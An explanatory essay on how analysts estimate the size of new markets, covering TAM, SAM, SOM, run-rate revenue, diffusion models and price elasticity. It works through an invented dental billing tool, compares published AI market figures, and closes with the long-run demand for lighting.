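# Estimating the Size of a New Market, and What "Practically Unbounded" Means for AI Business

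## What a market size figure says

A market size is an estimate of how much customers spend, or could spend, on a kind of product in a year. Founders include one in their first pitch to investors. Companies about to list on a stock exchange include one in their prospectus (Form S-1), which they file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives one of the largest, $28.5 trillion. The company launches rockets, sells satellite internet and has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026.

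SpaceX would not have to earn the money. Its revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, roughly one fifteen-hundredth of the figure. What would have to be true is that customers outside China and Russia, which the company left out, would pay $28.5 trillion in a year for the kinds of things SpaceX sells or plans to sell, if every one of them bought and bought only from SpaceX. That is still a lot to ask. The news site Axios, in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math*, set the figure against a world GDP of nearly $111 trillion, of which it would be about a quarter. (The comparison is rough. GDP includes only the value that each business adds, while revenue is the full price of every sale, so the revenues of all the world's companies add up to well over $111 trillion.)

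Checking a claim like this takes some vocabulary, which is easier to learn on a much smaller market.

### TAM, SAM and SOM

The $28.5 trillion is a total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue a seller would earn if every possible customer bought from it and no rival sold anything. Two narrower figures usually go with it, as in TechTarget's *TAM SAM SOM*. The serviceable market (SAM) is the part of the TAM that the seller can reach with its present products, regions and sales channels. The obtainable market (SOM) is the part of the SAM that the seller can expect to win against rivals in a stated period.

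An invented company sells an AI tool that fills in and submits dental practices' insurance claims, and writes the appeal when an insurer refuses one. The company's country has 150,000 dental practices and the tool costs each practice $6,000 a year, so the TAM is 150,000 × $6,000, or $900 million a year.

The tool works with only two of the record-keeping programs that dentists use, and 60,000 practices have one of them. That makes the SAM 60,000 × $6,000, or $360 million. The founders think they can sign up one in ten of those practices within three years, and they expect the rest to choose a rival or keep their billing clerks. The SOM is then 6,000 × $6,000, or $36 million.

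Anyone with a list of dentists can check the TAM's customer count. The SAM depends on the product, and it grows when the engineers connect the tool to another record-keeping program. The SOM is a judgement about what rivals and customers will do, so it is the least certain of the three, but it is the only one that bears directly on what the company will earn.

Even the TAM assumes that all 150,000 practices would pay $6,000, though some would pay no more than $2,000. It also ignores the cost of serving them. *Total Addressable Market* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2015), a Credit Suisse guide for investors, defines TAM as the revenue from a 100 percent share of a market that a company "could serve while creating shareholder value". Creating value here means earning a higher return on the money invested than the cost of capital, the return investors require for risking their money. Suppose that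 30,000 of the dental practices keep such poor records that supporting each one costs the company $8,000 a year. The company would lose $2,000 on each sale to them, so the stricter definition excludes these practices, and the TAM falls to 120,000 × $6,000, or $720 million. Mauboussin and Callahan complain that executives and investors use the term all the time but few define it properly.

Sources also define these terms differently. Boston University's teaching slides *Market sizing Meet SAM and TAM* (2022) define the "addressable market" as the customers who care about the product and whom the seller can realistically reach. The "total available market" also includes people who could use the product but whom the seller cannot reach. A founder who learned from those slides would call $360 million the addressable market for dental billing, while one who learned from TechTarget would say $900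 million, and both would be using the term correctly. Comparing two companies' figures is therefore useful only if one knows which definition each company used.

### Five amounts behind one headline

A headline about "the dental billing market" could refer to any of five amounts. The table gives each of them for the invented country.

| Quantity | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money passing through the platform | 150,000 practices × $600,000 in insurance claims | $90 billion |
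| Spending on the thing being replaced | 150,000 practices × $40,000 in billing clerks' pay | $6 billion |
| Benefit to users | 150,000 practices × $25,000 in savings and recovered claims | $3.75 billion |
| Revenue of all sellers | 30,000 practices that buy such a tool × $6,000 | $180 million |
| Revenue of one seller | 1,500 practices × $6,000 | $9 million |

The top three rows assume that every practice uses a billing tool. The bottom two are actual sales in the past year. The largest amount is ten thousand times the smallest.

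The $90 billion is what insurers pay dentists. It would pass through the sellers' software, but the sellers would keep only their fees, which would be 1 percent of it even if every practice signed up. Marketplaces and payment companies publish similar totals, which a careless reader can easily mistake for the companies' revenue.

For AI, the most important amount is spending on the thing being replaced. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was likely to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion. Anthropic reached that number by counting all the human labour that AI models could do, rather than software spending. By comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, took in a combined $2.4 trillion in 2025.

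In the dental example, this substitution would mean announcing a TAM of $6 billion, the clerks' total pay. That would be correct as a revenue figure only if every practice paid the software company $40,000 a year, the same as it now pays its clerk. A practice would then save nothing by switching, and would have a reason to switch only if the tool were faster or better than the clerk. At the actual price of $6,000, the seller receives 15 percent of the wage. The clerks' total pay is useful as a rough measure of how much work there is to do, but turning it into a revenue figure requires an assumption about price, which often goes unstated.

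Benefit to users is harder to observe than the other four because no invoice records it. In the example, the tool does half of the clerk's work, which saves $20,000, and recovers $5,000 in claims that the practice would otherwise have written off. The practice pays $6,000 for this $25,000 benefit and keeps the remaining $19,000, which economists call consumer surplus. The seller's value capture, the share of the benefit that it keeps, is at most 24 percent, and less after it pays its own suppliers. A product can therefore benefit its users greatly even if its sellers make little money.

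Most people take the size of an existing market to mean the total revenue of its sellers. *Market sizing analysis*, a University of Waterloo student handout, lists several ways to calculate it: add up every company's sales, add up what buyers spend, or count the units sold. A unit count must be multiplied by a price to get a dollar figure. The sellers' and buyers' totals should agree when they cover the same transactions, but in practice sales taxes, middlemen's margins and inaccurate survey answers make them differ.

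A seller's market share is its revenue divided by the revenue of all sellers over the same period. The invented company took in $9 million of $180 million, a share of 5 percent. Its $9 million is also 1 percent of the TAM and 0.15 percent of the clerks' pay. A company will cite the 5 percent if it wants to look dominant and the 0.15 percent if it wants to look as if it has barely started.

### Run-rate revenue and yearly revenue

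Suppose the company with $9 million in revenue had 500 paying practices in January and 2,500 in December, and grew steadily in between. It averaged 1,500 practices over the year, which at $6,000 each gives yearly revenue of $9 million. In December alone, it billed 2,500 practices $500 each, or $1.25 million. Multiplying that by twelve gives $15 million in run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Both figures are accurate, but a founder raising money in January will quote the higher one.

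AI companies often quote run-rates because they grow so fast that last year's revenue is a poor guide to their present size. The software developer Willison (2026) collected the run-rates Anthropic announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, more than $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic had not taken in close to $47 billion in any twelve months up to that May, but the figure was a good measure of the pace of sales at the time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for July to September as $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Revenue for April to June was therefore about $11.6 billion, and four such quarters would add up to about $46 billion.

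A run-rate is misleading when it is based on an unusual month. Willison cites an anonymously sourced report that one business spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month because it had set no usage limits for its staff. Multiplied by twelve, that spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate. A seasonal lull would make the run-rate too low.

Companies also calculate run-rate differently, so two companies' figures may not measure the same thing. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, notes that run-rate is not a measure under US accounting rules, and that some companies scale up recent bookings (orders that customers have signed)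 while others scale up revenue.

### A forecast and a ceiling

Unlike a run-rate, a TAM mostly describes sales that have not taken place, and it has no date attached. Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* notes that a TAM is neither a forecast nor a valuation. "Sellers of dental billing tools will take in $400 million in 2029" is a forecast that anyone can check in 2030, while "The market is $900 million" is a TAM and doesn't predict sales in any particular year.

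A TAM covers everyone who could buy, so it can be higher than the market ceiling, the level at which sales stop growing because everyone who will buy has bought. If 50,000 dentists would never replace their clerks with the tool at any price, sales will level off at 100,000 practices and $600 million, two thirds of the TAM. The industry might take five years or thirty to reach that level.

The limit on a company's sales can also rise when a lower price brings in new buyers or the company starts selling something else. Amazon's 1997 prospectus, according to Axios, described only the worldwide market for books, then worth $90 billion. Amazon later expanded well beyond books, so an investor who treated that figure as a permanent limit on its sales would have undervalued the company.

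To check a claim like SpaceX's, a sceptic has to examine which products the company counted, how many customers it assumed for them, and what it assumed they would pay. The company's later earnings will not settle the question, since SpaceX could take in a tiny fraction of $28.5 trillion for ever without contradicting its own estimate.

### Who produces market figures

Founders estimate a market partly to decide whether to enter it. *Estimate the Total Addressable Market (TAM) for the Beachhead Market*, a startup workbook chapter from O'Reilly, applies this to the "beachhead", the first narrow group of customers a company will go after. It warns that a market can be too large for a new company to muster the resources to compete, or too small to support it. The same founders will want a larger number when they seek funding.

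Investors use market size to judge how far a company's revenue could grow. Corporate Finance Institute's *Total Addressable Market (TAM)* describes a private equity firm using TAM to judge whether an acquisition is likely to pay for itself. Stock market investors reason similarly. Mauboussin and Callahan attribute about a third of the value of the S&P 500 since 1960 to the payoff investors expected from investments companies had not yet made, and an analyst cannot estimate that payoff without some idea of how much room a company has to grow.

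Banks employ both research analysts, who write guides like Mauboussin and Callahan's, and dealmakers, who help prepare the listing and earn fees when the shares sell. Dina describes bankers building the TAM from industry data and their own models to show buyers how much growth is left.

Much of that industry data comes from market research firms such as IDC and Gartner, which track sales by product category. TechTarget calls looking up a third party's figure the simplest way to get a TAM. Consultancies such as McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group also publish market estimates and use them to advise clients on where to invest. SpaceX's prospectus lists 41 reports and data sources, including a Grand View Research forecast for broadband, a McKinsey paper on the cost of data centres and the World Bank's GDP tables. SpaceX commissioned none of them, but it combined them with its management's own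 estimates and cautioned investors against "undue reliance" on the result. The total can be unsound even when every outside source is sound, because the company chooses which sources to use and which figures to multiply together.

Finally, economists measure wages, output and consumer surplus, usually to find out how a whole economy is doing or who gains from a new technology. They seldom try to size a market for a seller. When a company cites an economist's wage total in a prospectus, it presents what employers pay their workers as what they might one day pay a software company.

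## How analysts estimate the size of a new market

An analyst can estimate the market for a product that people already buy by adding up the sellers' revenue. A new product has little revenue, so the analyst starts instead from customers' total spending, the number of customers, what they use now, or how quickly an earlier product spread. Converting any of these into a market size takes at least one assumption, and most of the disagreement between estimates comes from that step.

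### Top-down estimates

A top-down estimate starts from a large known total and multiplies it by assumed fractions. For the dental billing tool, the total could be the $90 billion a year that insurers pay dentists. The analyst might assume that practices spend one fifteenth of that, $6 billion, on billing clerks, and that software sellers could earn 15 percent of the $6 billion. The estimate is then $900 million.

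The starting total is usually reliable, because a statistics office or trade body publishes it. The fractions are much less reliable. Nobody has data on what share of dentists' billing costs will go to AI software, and an analyst who guessed 5 percent instead of 15 would get $300 million on equally good evidence. The errors also multiply, so if three assumed fractions are each double the true value, the estimate will be eight times too large.

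Some analysts multiply by a growth rate instead. The consultancy Bain (2024) estimated that the market for AI-related hardware and software would grow by 40 to 55 percent a year and reach $780 billion to $990 billion by 2027. The starting point, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Market Will Surge to Near $1 Trillion by 2027*, was $185 billion in 2023. Four years at 40 percent turn $185 billion into $711 billion, and four years at 55 percent turn it into $1,068 billion, so Bain's published range must rest on rates nearer 43 and 52 percent. The gap between $711 billion and $1,068 billion is almost twice the size of the whole market in 2023, and it comes entirely from the choice of growth rate. (Bain called its result a total addressable market, though it is a forecast for a particular year.)

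### Bottom-up estimates

Analysts make a bottom-up estimate by multiplying the number of likely customers by what each would pay, as with 150,000 practices at $6,000 each. Its advantage is that the founders can test the inputs by ringing fifty practices, offering them the tool at $6,000 and seeing how many sign. The estimate can still be wrong if the founders overlook some customers or assume that all the rest would pay as much as the keenest fifty.

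For AI as a whole, the bond investment firm PIMCO worked through a bottom-up calculation in 2025. It wanted to know how many users the industry was building for, so it began with a year's spending on servers. It measured their output in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. PIMCO describes each person's usage only as typical for a consumer, but its other figures imply about 10,000 tokens a day. The calculation then runs as follows:

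- $200 billion ÷ $350,000 per server = about 571,000 servers.
- 571,000 servers × 2,000 tokens a second × 50 percent utilisation = about 571 million tokens a second, or 49 trillion a day.
- 49 trillion tokens ÷ 10,000 tokens per user = about 4.9 billion monthly users.
- 4.9 billion users × $20 a month × 12 months = about $1.2 trillion a year.

Changing one input at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each. PIMCO gives a range of 2 billion to 8 billion users, depending on how fast the servers are and how heavily people use them. The last row is an invented case in which one user in ten pays for a subscription and the rest use a free version.

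| Case | Monthly users | Average payment per month | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMCO's main figures | 4.9 billion | $20 | $1.18 trillion |
| Fewest users in PIMCO's range | 2 billion | $20 | $480 billion |
| Most users in PIMCO's range | 8 billion | $20 | $1.92 trillion |
| One user in ten pays | 4.9 billion | $2 | $118 billion |

The 4.9 billion is the number of users the servers could handle, not an estimate of demand. PIMCO points out that filling that capacity would require more than half the world's population, unless software agents and other automated users made up much of the total.

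The number of users also matters less than it seems to. If each person used ten times as many tokens, the same servers could handle only 490 million people, and revenue would stay at $1.2 trillion only if each of them paid $200 a month. The result depends mainly on the price of a given amount of computing, which in PIMCO's example is about $66 per million tokens. At that price, servers that cost $200 billion would bring in almost six times their cost every year (before electricity, buildings and staff). Profits on that scale would tempt rivals to buy more servers and charge less. PIMCO raises the same possibility, asking when computing capacity would outgrow demand and set off rapid price cuts.

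### What customers spend or gain now

An analyst can also start with the product or labour that the new product would replace. The dental practices pay their billing clerks $6 billion a year. The tool does half of the clerks' work, so it could replace $3 billion of that spending. The tool costs $6,000 and saves $20,000 of labour, so its price is 30 percent of what it replaces. The market estimate is therefore 30 percent of $3 billion, which is again $900 million.

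AI companies that use the $6 billion wage bill as their estimate of the market get a figure that is too high. The method can also give a figure that is too low, because it leaves out potential customers who currently spend nothing on billing. A dentist who has no clerk and does the paperwork himself or herself adds nothing to the $6 billion, but might pay $6,000 for the tool. The cheaper the new product is compared with the old one, the more such customers there are likely to be.

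A value-based estimate multiplies the benefit to each buyer by the share of that benefit the seller can charge. For the dental tool, the benefit is $25,000 and the share is 24 percent. A trial in a few practices would give a fairly good idea of the benefit, but it could not show what the share will be once there are competitors. If a second company offers an equally good tool for $3,000, the first will have to charge about the same. The share then falls to 12 percent and the market halves, even though the tool benefits each dentist as much as before.

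PIMCO applied a value-based check to its own $1.2 trillion figure, which is about 4 percent of US GDP. If AI's only benefit were saving labour, workers' share of national income would have to fall by 4 percentage points for businesses to afford that amount. PIMCO compares this with the 5-point fall between 2000 and 2010, when much American manufacturing moved abroad.

That check is too generous because it assumes the AI industry collects everything its customers save. Customers would need to keep some of the savings to have a reason to buy. If they kept half, the savings would have to be $2.4 trillion and labour's share would have to fall by about 8 points. The check is also too strict, because PIMCO compares payments from 4.9 billion users with the income of one country of 340 million people. World GDP is nearly $111 trillion, and $1.2 trillion is only about 1 percent of that. PIMCO concluded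 that investors must be counting on AI to generate new products and ideas as well as to cut costs.

### Analogies and surveys

To estimate by analogy, an analyst picks an earlier product that resembles the new one, finds out how many people bought it and how fast, and assumes the new product will sell as widely and as quickly. If electronic record-keeping took twelve years to reach two thirds of the invented country's dental practices, the billing tool might also reach 100,000 practices in twelve years.

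The estimate then depends on which product the analyst chooses, and two analysts can pick very different ones from the same decade. *The AI Supercycle* (Whalen, 2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, compared today's spending on information technology with that of the early commercial internet and put growth at 14 percent in both 1996 and 2025. By Whalen's figures, however, that growth meant roughly $100 billion of extra spending in a $700 billion market in 1996, and almost $600 billion in a $4.2 trillion market in 2025. PIMCO instead likened AI's contribution to economic growth to the fibre-optic investment boom of the 1990s, which ended in a crash. Analysts also tend to choose products that succeeded, because the failures left fewer sales records and fewer people remember them.

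In a survey of buying intention, the analyst describes the product and its price to a sample of possible customers and asks how likely they are to buy. Suppose 120 of 400 dentists, or 30 percent, answer "definitely". Across the whole market, that would be 45,000 practices and $270 million a year. Saying yes doesn't commit anyone to buying, so the analyst lowers this figure. If half of the people who said "definitely" to similar software in the past went on to buy it, the estimate becomes $135 million. The discount affects the estimate as much as the survey does, and it has to come from another product, so the analyst again has to choose a good analogy.

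Respondents may also be judging something they have hardly used. According to IDC's *The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* (2026), businesses' planned AI spending rests largely on productivity gains that they expect but have not yet measured. Many business leaders told IDC that fear of missing out was partly why they were spending. Once the results come in, businesses could raise or cut their planned spending within a single budget year.

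### The Bass diffusion model

These methods give little detail about timing. For that, analysts use a diffusion model, an equation for how the number of users of a new product rises over time towards a ceiling. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known one in 1969.

The model needs three numbers. The ceiling, m, is the number of customers who will ever buy. The other two, p and q, determine how quickly they do it. If F is the share of the ceiling already reached, then the chance per year that a remaining buyer adopts now is

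p + qF

The coefficient p, which Bass called innovation, is the chance that someone buys when nobody else has. It accounts for people who respond to an advertisement or go looking for such a product. The coefficient q, which he called imitation, is the added chance due to other people's purchases, for instance when a dentist hears about the tool from a colleague.

Values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 are fairly ordinary for past products. With these values, each of the 100,000 practices in the dental tool's ceiling has a 3 percent chance per year of buying at launch. When half of them have the tool, the chance for each of the others is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year.

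New sales depend on this chance and on how many buyers remain. The remaining share is 1 − F, so the share of the ceiling that adopts per year is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) = p + (q − p)F − qF²

Sales rise at first because each new customer makes others more likely to buy, then fall as few buyers are left. They peak when the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to F is zero, so q − p − 2qF = 0, or F = (q − p)/(2q). With the values above, this happens when adoption reaches 46 percent of the ceiling.

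Finding the date of the peak takes one more step. Integrating the equation from launch, when F = 0, gives

(p + qF) / (p(1 − F)) = e^((p + q)t)

where t is the number of years since launch. Putting in F = (q − p)/2q reduces the left side to q/p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

For p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, q/p is 12.67, its logarithm is 2.54, and 2.54 divided by 0.41 is about 6.2 years. New customers by then arrive at a rate of 11,000 practices a year, compared with 3,000 at launch. (If q is no larger than p there is no later peak, and sales are highest on the first day.)

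Revenue from a product that people buy once, such as a television, also peaks at this point. The billing tool is a subscription, so its revenue keeps rising after new sales begin to fall. At 6.2 years the sellers have about 46,000 customers paying $276 million a year, and revenue is still growing towards $600 million. The basic model leaves out cancellations, which every subscription business has, and an analyst who ignores them can badly misjudge the ceiling.

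### Why early sales say little about the ceiling

An analyst can borrow p and q from an earlier product and take m from a count of possible customers. Fitting all three numbers to only the first few years of sales is unreliable, because very different values of m can produce nearly the same early sales.

The first column of customer numbers in the table below uses the values above. The second shows the numbers if all 150,000 practices eventually buy, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.37.

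| Years after launch | Customers if the ceiling is 100,000 | Customers if the ceiling is 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,580 | 3,580 |
| 2 | 8,510 | 8,570 |
| 3 | 15,050 | 15,340 |
| 5 | 33,120 | 35,420 |
| 10 | 81,280 | 106,920 |

After three years the two columns differ by 2 percent, less than the effect of one good sales campaign. If N is the number of customers so far, sales per year are pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N². Both columns have pm = 3,000 and q − p = 0.35, so they differ only in the last term, which stays small until N is a sizable fraction of m.

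Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that the fitted ceiling tends to be too low. They studied nonlinear least squares, a standard fitting method, which chooses p, q and m to make the squared gaps between the equation and the data as small as possible. The ceiling it produced was often close to the number of customers in the last period of the data, as if the market were about to stop growing when the data ended.

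Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the model to twelve innovations and re-estimated it as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, although a true ceiling should not change just because more people have bought. With the same increase in adopters, the estimate of q fell by about 10 percent and that of p rose by about 15 percent.

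The Bass model might have been wrong for those products, so they also ran simulations in which it was correct by construction. The estimates drifted in the same way and by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing work, the estimated ceiling and p could each be 20 percent too low, and q 30 percent too high. For the dental tool, that would mean an estimated ceiling of 80,000 practices instead of 100,000. The bias was worse with noisy data, few data points, and sales still far from the true ceiling, all of which are typical of a new market. In tests on six innovations, making the model more flexible by adding free parameters mostly made the estimates drift more.

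A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), found that the estimates can also drift the opposite way, depending on the skew of the adoption curve (whether its longer tail lies before or after the peak). An analyst with three years of sales does not know the skew yet, so it is safer to base the ceiling on a count of possible customers and use the early sales to judge how fast the product is spreading.

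### What counts as "the AI market"

These methods require agreement on what the product is. Analysts do not agree on this for AI, and published estimates of the market's size in 2026 alone range from tens of billions of dollars to nearly three trillion.

The highest estimate comes from the market research firm Gartner, which forecast in November 2026 that worldwide AI spending would grow by 47.5 percent in 2027, to $4 trillion. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the 2026 total at $2.746 trillion. Of that, $1.563 trillion is infrastructure, $576 billion is services such as consulting and integration, and $458 billion is software. Generative AI models, which are what most people mean when they talk about AI, account for $28 billion, or 1 percent of the total.

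Gartner defines infrastructure broadly, and in May its list included rented cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, AI chips and devices (Gartner, 2026). Devices include ordinary consumer goods. In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) expected much of the growth in 2026 to come from AI built into products such as smartphones and PCs. Someone who replaces an old phone with one that has an AI chip may therefore add to "AI spending" without ever using the chip.

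A rough check shows how much this matters. Gartner's (2026) July forecast for all information technology put 2026 spending at $822 billion for data centre systems and $287 billion for rented infrastructure, a total of $1.109 trillion. The May forecast had $1.432 trillion for AI infrastructure. Even if the whole July total were for AI, more than $300 billion of the May figure would have to come from elsewhere, presumably devices and chips.

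IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts $497 billion of AI infrastructure spending for the year. This is less than a third of Gartner's figure because IDC counts only servers and storage. Gartner's figure for AI servers, nearly the same category, is $527.6 billion, about 6 percent higher than IDC's. Whalen's total for all AI spending, which adds platforms, applications and services to infrastructure, is about $940 billion, roughly a third of Gartner's total.

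Bain has published at least three large figures for AI, and each measures something different. The 2024 figure was a sales forecast. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, estimated the revenue the industry would need to cover its costs. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* explains that this is a yearly amount, and that existing applications could supply $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of it. The industry would need the same $6 trillion even if customers wanted very little AI. Toner (2026), in *AI Will Shift $4.7 Trillion in Profits*, counted profits that companies in every sector stand to gain or lose, most of which would never reach an AI seller as revenue.

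| Source | Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家, from Gartner | $28 billion | 2026 | Spending on generative AI models |
| IDC | $497 billion | 2026 | Spending on AI servers and storage |
| Whalen | $940 billion | 2026 | Infrastructure, platforms, applications and services |
| IT之家, from Gartner | $2.746 trillion | 2026 | The same kinds of spending, plus chips, networks and devices |
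| Bain | $780–990 billion | 2027 | Sales of AI-related hardware and software |
| Toner | $4.7 trillion | not a yearly market | Profits created, won and lost in all sectors |
| Quinn | $6 trillion | yearly by 2031 | Revenue needed to pay for the computing |
| IDC | $22.5 trillion | 2025–2031 in total | AI revenue plus effects on suppliers and household spending |

The broad totals also risk double counting, because one firm's revenue is another's cost. Suppose a chipmaker sells $60 million of chips to a company that builds them into servers. The builder sells the servers to a cloud company for $80 million, and the cloud company rents them to an AI developer for $110 million. The developer charges the dental software company $140 million to use its model, and dentists pay the software company $200 million. The five sales add up to $590 million, but the dentists have paid only $200 million,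 and every other firm's revenue comes out of that.

Gartner did not make clear in its May release whether its total excludes such overlaps. Its list includes servers, the chips inside them and the cloud capacity that runs on them, so some double counting is likely. Rented AI capacity can explain only a little of it, because Gartner (2026) put that capacity at about $42 billion for the year in August, a small amount compared with servers. The overlap between chips and servers could be much larger.

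In a building boom, a year's spending on equipment can far exceed what end users pay that year, because cloud companies buy servers to rent out over several years. John-David Lovelock, the Gartner analyst who led the May forecast, said that AI spending had so far come mainly from technology companies and the largest cloud providers. Much of the $2.7 trillion is therefore money that the AI industry and its suppliers pay one another in the hope of later sales.

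The narrow figures also have problems. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that end users would spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, including about $28 billion on generative models. Anthropic alone took in about $28 billion in the six months from April through September. Either Gartner counts most of that revenue in another category, such as software, or its figure for models is far too low. In either case, a founder who used $28 billion as the size of the market for AI models would underestimate it.

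A single firm can also change its definitions. In September 2025, Gartner put worldwide spending on AI services at $283 billion in 2025 and $325 billion in 2026, a rise of 15 percent. Four months later, Gartner (2026) put it at $439 billion and $589 billion, a rise of 34 percent. The 2025 figure grew by more than half between the two forecasts, even though most of that year was over before the first one, so Gartner had probably changed what it counted. Anyone who took the 2025 figure from the older forecast and the 2026 figure from the newer one would conclude that spending on AI services was more than doubling in a year.

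## What it means for a market to be practically unbounded

According to the business magazine Fortune (2026), investors and technology companies are putting roughly 2 percent of GDP a year into AI computing, on the premise that demand for it is "close to infinite". No demand is literally infinite, because buyers have limited money. Someone who calls a market practically unbounded may be making any of four claims, and good evidence for one may not support the others.

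| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distant ceiling | Sales can grow for the whole forecast period without nearing the market ceiling | Compare forecast sales in the final year with an independent estimate of the ceiling |
| Elastic demand | A lower price raises total spending | Measure how much more people buy after a price change that had nothing to do with demand |
| Endless wants | People would always use more of the service if they could | Watch whether use levels off among people who are rich or who get the service almost free |
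| Growing economy | The product raises buyers' incomes, and so what they can spend | Look for faster growth in output per person once many firms use the product |

Sales records can settle the claims about the ceiling and about prices, at least for the recent past. The claim that wants are endless is only partly testable, because nobody can observe demand for uses that haven't been invented. The claim about the economy is testable in principle, but the evidence may take decades to arrive.

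### A ceiling too far away to matter

Suppose the dental billing company, with its 1,500 customers, doubles in size every year. It would have 12,000 customers after three years and 96,000 after six, just short of the market ceiling of 100,000. The ceiling makes practically no difference to a three-year plan, but it would prevent the company from doubling again in the seventh year. Raising the ceiling tenfold would allow only about three more years of doubling. A claim that a market is practically unbounded therefore has to include a growth rate and an end date.

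Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion in funding rounds in the spring of 2026. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates how much revenue would justify those valuations. In the more demanding case, investors want a return of 15 percent a year, and by the tenth year the companies keep 25 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs, taxes and investment. OpenAI's revenue would then have to grow by 49 percent a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41 percent, reaching a combined $2.79 trillion. If investors accept 10 percent and the companies keep 40 cents, a combined $733 billion would be enough.

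Peterson compared these amounts with three assumed sizes for everything that customers worldwide might spend on AI software and services in 2036.

| All customers' spending in 2036 | Share the two companies need, demanding case | Share they need, easier case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

A $2 trillion market would be 28 times the two companies' combined sales pace at the time of those funding rounds, but still too small in the demanding case. At $10 trillion, market size would hardly limit the companies' growth. The three sizes are Peterson's assumptions, so the calculation shows how large the market must be without predicting its actual size.

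### When a lower price brings in more money

The claim about prices turns on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, the quantity sold at price P is

Q = A·P^(−e)

where A is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Revenue is price times quantity:

R = P·Q = A·P^(1−e)

A 90 percent price cut multiplies P by 0.1, and so multiplies revenue by 0.1^(1−e), which is the same as 10^(e−1).

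| Elasticity e | Quantity after a 90% price cut | Revenue after a 90% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of its old level |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | 1.26 times as much |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Revenue grows as the price falls only if e is above 1, and higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit. In the last row, sellers must supply 31.6 times as many units for 3.2 times the revenue, which is profitable only if the cost of each unit has fallen about as far as the price.

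An elasticity measured at one price can be badly wrong at another. Sellers of dental billing tools have 30,000 customers paying $6,000 each, or $180 million a year. If elasticity stayed at 1.5 as the price fell to $600, they would have about 949,000 customers, but the country has only 150,000 dental practices. Even if every practice paid $600, the sellers would take in $90 million, half of what they earn now.

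If a market's buyers have a fixed income, the price elasticity of demand has to drop to about 1 or lower at some price, though that can take a very long time. If it stayed constant at a value above 1, the buyers' spending would grow without limit as the price approached zero and would eventually exceed their income.

### Two centuries of cheaper light

Artificial light is one of the few services with price records long enough to show this happening. The economist William Nordhaus pointed out in 1996 that the price of light had fallen much further than the price of the fuels people burned for it, because lamps had improved. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens, the unit of light output, and a sixty-watt bulb gives about 700. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) uses Nordhaus's estimates of lamp efficiency to work out what British consumers paid for light and how much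 they used. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, with all money in pounds of the year 2000.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Total spending | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £144 million | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £923 million | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £2.6 billion | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £2.8 billion | 1.0% |
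| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £1.9 billion | 0.2% |

The average person in 1800 used as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000, the average person used the equivalent of two sixty-watt bulbs burning day and night, including the lighting in streets, shops and offices. Over the nineteenth century, the price of light fell 32-fold and total spending on it rose 18-fold. Over the twentieth century, the price fell another hundredfold, and total spending ended about a quarter lower even though there were more people and their incomes were five times as high.

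Rising incomes would have increased spending on light whatever happened to its price, so Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of income and price separately. They fitted a model to every fifty-year window in the records and averaged the results for each year. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s and peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s. It dropped below 1 around 1900 and stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest of the twentieth century. They suggest that gas and kerosene lamps made light good enough for people to work, study and go out after dark, so each price cut opened up new uses, and that once those activities were part of everyday life, further price cuts had less effect on how much light people used.

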